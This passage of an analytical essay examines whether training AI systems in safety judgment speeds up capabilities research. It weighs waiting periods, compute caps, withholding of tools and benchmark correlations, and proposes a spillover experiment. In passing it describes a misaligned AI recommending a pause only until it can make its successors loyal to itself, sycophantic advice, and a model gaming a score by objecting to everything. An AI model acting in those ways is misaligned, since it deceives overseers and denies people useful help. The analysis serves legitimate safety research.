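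Even in a stag hunt, each side needs to expect the other to hold back. A commenter on Dai's essay points out that many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the power to coordinate the world. AI companies may be in a similar position. According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, the big AI laboratories have themselves promoted the idea of deliberately slowing capabilities. This suggests that some developers would listen to an AI that recommended caution, but also that ignorance isn't the only obstacle, and that better ways of making and checking agreements might achieve more than better advice.

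A company with a lead can slow down without an agreement with its rivals, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." It can do so only for as long as its lead lasts, so this works best for a company far ahead. If better judgment about safety also sped up capabilities work, the lead could grow if only that company had this judgment. But if its rivals had it too, everyone would reach dangerous capabilities sooner and the lead would give the company less time.

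The companies that would have to slow down also train the AI systems that might advise them to. The essay on good AI reasoning as an off-ramp warns that developers will have an incentive to train away concerns their systems raise about AI development. A company could thus keep the improvement in research judgment while removing the tendency to recommend stopping. AI systems may also tell users what they want to hear. And if different systems gave different advice, cautious groups could listen to cautious systems while others raced ahead, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma.

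Dai's plan depends on the advisers already being trustworthy. Dai intends it for people who are fairly confident that AI systems near human level will share human aims but worry about what comes after. If those systems had other aims, training them in strategy could make it easier for them to take over. A commenter on the essay adds that a somewhat misaligned AI with good strategic judgment would be especially dangerous if it worked out how to make its successors loyal to itself. Such an AI might recommend a pause, but only until it had worked out how to do this.

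## Ways to improve safety judgment with less spillover

Anyone who trains an AI system to judge safety questions also chooses what to train it on, who may use it and how much of the work to publish. These choices affect spillover even if wisdom and research taste can't be perfectly separated.

### Training on risks and arguments

A company could train a model to judge whether an AI agent behaved dangerously, whether an argument about AI risk is flawed, or which of two safety proposals is better. It would leave out data on what capabilities researchers most want to know, such as which training recipe lowers a model's prediction error. The model would still pick up some general research habits, but few facts about training methods.

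TASTE and the Conceptual Reasoning Index both contain expert verdicts suitable for training. But TASTE has only 92 pairs of proposals, while Wen, Si and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas. Good verdicts are also expensive because researchers need to discuss their disagreements. Some disagreements that Baig and colleagues recorded arose because one researcher had misread a proposal, so a company that skipped the discussions would train its model on some of those mistakes.

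How the company scores the verdicts matters too. R-Judge, a test of judging risk, contains 571 records of AI agents at work, and a model has to say whether each is safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's warnings that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.69. The paper found that this F1 is higher than that of five of the 21 models with usable results, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A company that trained for a high F1 could therefore end up with a model that objects to everything. Such a model would probably have little spillover,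 but nobody would want its advice. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, would give it only 0.5.

This option's main weakness is that training on safety topics can also teach general research skills. To judge a proposal for detecting deception, for example, a model has to assess whether the experiment could tell deception from an honest mistake, which takes experimental taste. A company could reduce the overlap by pairing equally well-designed proposals, so that the better one is simply the one that addresses a more serious risk. The model would then learn less about spotting bad designs, which safety researchers also need to do.

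### Reserving new models for safety work

A company can also give its safety researchers models with better judgment before its capabilities researchers get them. In November 2026 Anthropic committed to an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait applies only to capabilities research, so safety researchers could use the model from the first day.

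Anthropic's chief executive proposes a longer wait, set by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes speed limits on AI systems improving AI among five principles for legislation. The passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every ten weeks, and each makes researchers 20 percent more productive than the last. Safety researchers always have the newest model. If capabilities researchers must wait 14 days for it, they have it for eight weeks out of ten, so their average gain is 16 percent. By the (1 + *s*)/(1 + *c*) test, safety is then only about 3 percent ahead. If they must wait 60 days, they have the newest model for ten days in seventy, and safety is 17 percent ahead.

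Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a 60-to-90-day wait, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

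Separately, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project estimates from its modeling that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The effect is this small because other research continues during the delay, so the company will have better methods when training starts. The 14-day wait, by contrast, applies again with each new model and restricts the research itself.

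Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a delay sets a company back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to projects that include alignment, which is harder to explain this way. They take their research taste with them, so the move reserves human as well as AI judgment for safety.

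### Reserving computing power

Computing power is easier to measure than good judgment. Larsen and Dean propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have auditors check the figures, and move chips from capabilities research to serving customers and other research. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of the company's compute, and other research, including safety, rises from 4 to 11 percent. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and say that this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

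Better research taste would weaken such a cap, because a company could get more from the chips it had left. As a rough illustration, suppose all the compute in Larsen and Dean's example goes to experiments and coding is unlimited. With the exponent of 0.65 from the AI Futures Model, the cut from 64 to 19 percent would reduce research effort to about 45 percent of its earlier level. Research taste 2.2 times as good would make up for the cut. A waiting period limits the company's access to that better taste, so the two measures complement each other. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and think combining them would be best if politics allowed it.

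Both measures fail if companies can relabel their research. Dean and Larsen argue in the full version that better auditing could limit errors to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. But an auditor who knows which program ran on which chip still has to decide what the research was for. For example, a safety team may develop a method that helps a weak model teach a stronger one, and another team may use it for capabilities research a month later. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, faces the same problem. It suggests allowing companies to use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Auditors would have to recognize when someone was using a newer model for AI research, perhaps just by discussing with it why an experiment had failed.

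Spillover also weakens the economic case for reserving chips early. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking chips from customers to do more safety work early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the risk starts lower. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also takes chips from capabilities research. The starting risks are assumptions, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparing the rules. In the model, a company loses little by committing chips to safety before it knows which safety technology will work, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. This exception matters here because improving research judgment is safety work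 that could also advance capabilities.

### Withholding data, tools and trained judges

A safety group could also publish less. Baig and colleagues, for instance, share TASTE with AI safety researchers who fill out a form. This may keep the answers out of some companies' training data, but the paper explains how to build the test, so another company could hire ten researchers and make its own.

Withholding something that rivals can rebuild only delays their use of it. If a trained judge would speed up a rival's capabilities research by 10 percent, and the rival needs five months to rebuild it, withholding it prevents about half a month of progress. Leading companies could probably rebuild it quickly. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

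Withholding a judge can also hold back a rival's safety research. If the judge would have made that research 30 percent faster, the rival's safety team loses 1.5 months' worth of extra work over the five months. Amodei argues that companies can adopt one another's safety innovations once they are published, and withholding gives up that benefit. So restricting access makes the most sense for tools that help capabilities research more than safety research, or that help safety research mainly at the company that built them. A group could in principle share a judge only with a rival's safety team, but it would have little control over how the rival used it.

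The records of thousands of experiments, or of experts arguing over proposals, are the most useful thing to withhold because they could take a competitor years to collect. A description of a training method might save a competitor only a few weeks. A trained judge falls between the two. A safety group could keep the judge's weights private and let people ask it questions, but a rival with access could collect its verdicts and train a copy on them. If 6,000 good answers are enough, as they were for GPT-4.1 on a related task, limiting questions per user would help only if the rival had few accounts. The weights could also be stolen.

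News that a method works is the hardest thing to withhold, because competitors who hear it know what to try even if they never see the data.

### Correlating safety scores with general ability

To choose among these options, safety researchers need to know how much spillover a given kind of training causes. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known way to compare safety tests with general ability. They wanted to know when companies could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

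The researchers first gave a set of models twelve capabilities tests, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the results on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the tests on which the models differed most. Each model's value on that combination is its capabilities score. For the 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in results. Finally, for each safety test, they measured how closely the models' ranking on that test matched their ranking by capabilities score.

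For *n* models without ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, this measure (the Spearman correlation) is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences sum to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80 percent. Ren and colleagues count anything under 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capabilities tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average.

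| Test (a higher score is safer) | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful, power-seeking play in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

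More capable models tended to know more about what is ethical but not to behave better, and on the last two tests they tended to do worse. This suggests training models to behave well when giving advice, for example by telling a researcher when a favorite project is dangerous, since making models more capable wouldn't produce that behavior by itself. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on the distinction between knowledge and behavior without measuring how each test relates to general ability, and the models they tested are now old.

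The choice of score can change how closely a measure of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, tracks what the model knows. Calibration measured by the size of the mismatch had a correlation of only 20.1 percent with accuracy on a general knowledge test, compared with 95.5 percent when measured by the Brier score. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent confidence, while another is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, and lower is better. Someone who compared models' safety forecasts by Brier score, as Kanke did with forecasts of experiments, would partly be measuring how much the models knew.

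Later studies found similar problems. In the R-Judge study, Wang and colleagues found that balanced accuracy correlated with general knowledge at 0.71, but the share of safe records a model correctly cleared correlated with it at only 0.16. They also found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared when they tested eighteen. The three Anthropic models that were tested on both TASTE and TasteVal are therefore far too few to show how safety judgment relates to experimental taste.

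*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared 53 models on 56 tests. Safety tests meant to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently, and accuracy on BBQ, a social bias test, matched scores on reasoning tests better than scores on other bias tests. A single test of safety judgment could be just as misleading, so researchers would need several before drawing conclusions about the skill.

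Even with good tests, these correlations can't measure spillover directly. They show whether more capable models also do better on a safety test, not how training for safety affects capabilities. Training a model on ethics questions may do nothing for its experiments, despite the 82 percent correlation. It is more dangerous to assume that a low correlation means little spillover. Calibration hardly improved with general ability by one measure, but a model trained to be well calibrated might waste far fewer experiments on lucky results. The correlations are most useful for finding kinds of judgment that won't improve automatically as companies make models more capable.

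### An experiment on spillover itself

To measure spillover directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on verdicts about risks, arguments and safety proposals, train a second copy on the same number of verdicts from an unrelated field such as history, and leave a third without extra training. They would then give all three copies new tests of safety judgment, along with capabilities tasks like those in TasteVal.

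TasteVal's eight tasks would be far too few. The test of longer thinking by Opus 5.0 had an interval of 0.86 to 2.18. If that test used all eight tasks, and errors shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, researchers would need about 110 tasks for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent improvement in the compute multiplier, and about 390 for a 10 percent improvement. With six runs per task for each copy, at the Opus 5.5 average of $282 per run, the runs would cost about $560,000 for 110 tasks or $2 million for 390. Writing the tasks, at 30 hours each, would take 3,300 or 11,700 hours.

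Spillover would be the best explanation if the safety-trained copy needed clearly less GPU time than both of the others. The case would be stronger if doubling the safety data reduced GPU time further, or if the transcripts showed the copy repeating runs and checking whether results were due to chance more often. If the history-trained copy improved just as much, the gain would come from practice at making judgments in general. A company could then get the same gain without any safety data, though the safety training would still have sped up capabilities.

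The evidence would count against spillover if training improved safety judgment a lot and the results ruled out all but a tiny saving in GPU time. An estimated saving of zero would be weak evidence if its uncertainty interval extended to 20 percent. A failure to improve capabilities would also be weak evidence if the training hadn't improved safety judgment.

A safety-trained copy might also do worse on capabilities tasks because it had become cautious and refused some. That would look like negative spillover, but a company might be able to remove the refusals with a little more training and keep the better judgment. Researchers should score refusals separately and test the copy again after trying to remove them. They should also train all three copies further on ordinary capabilities data, as a company would. If the safety-trained copy then lost its advantage, the safety training would have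 brought forward an improvement the company would have made anyway.

A large positive result could cause spillover if the researchers published the recipe. They would be wise to agree before the first run on who will see such a result, while none of them has one to announce.
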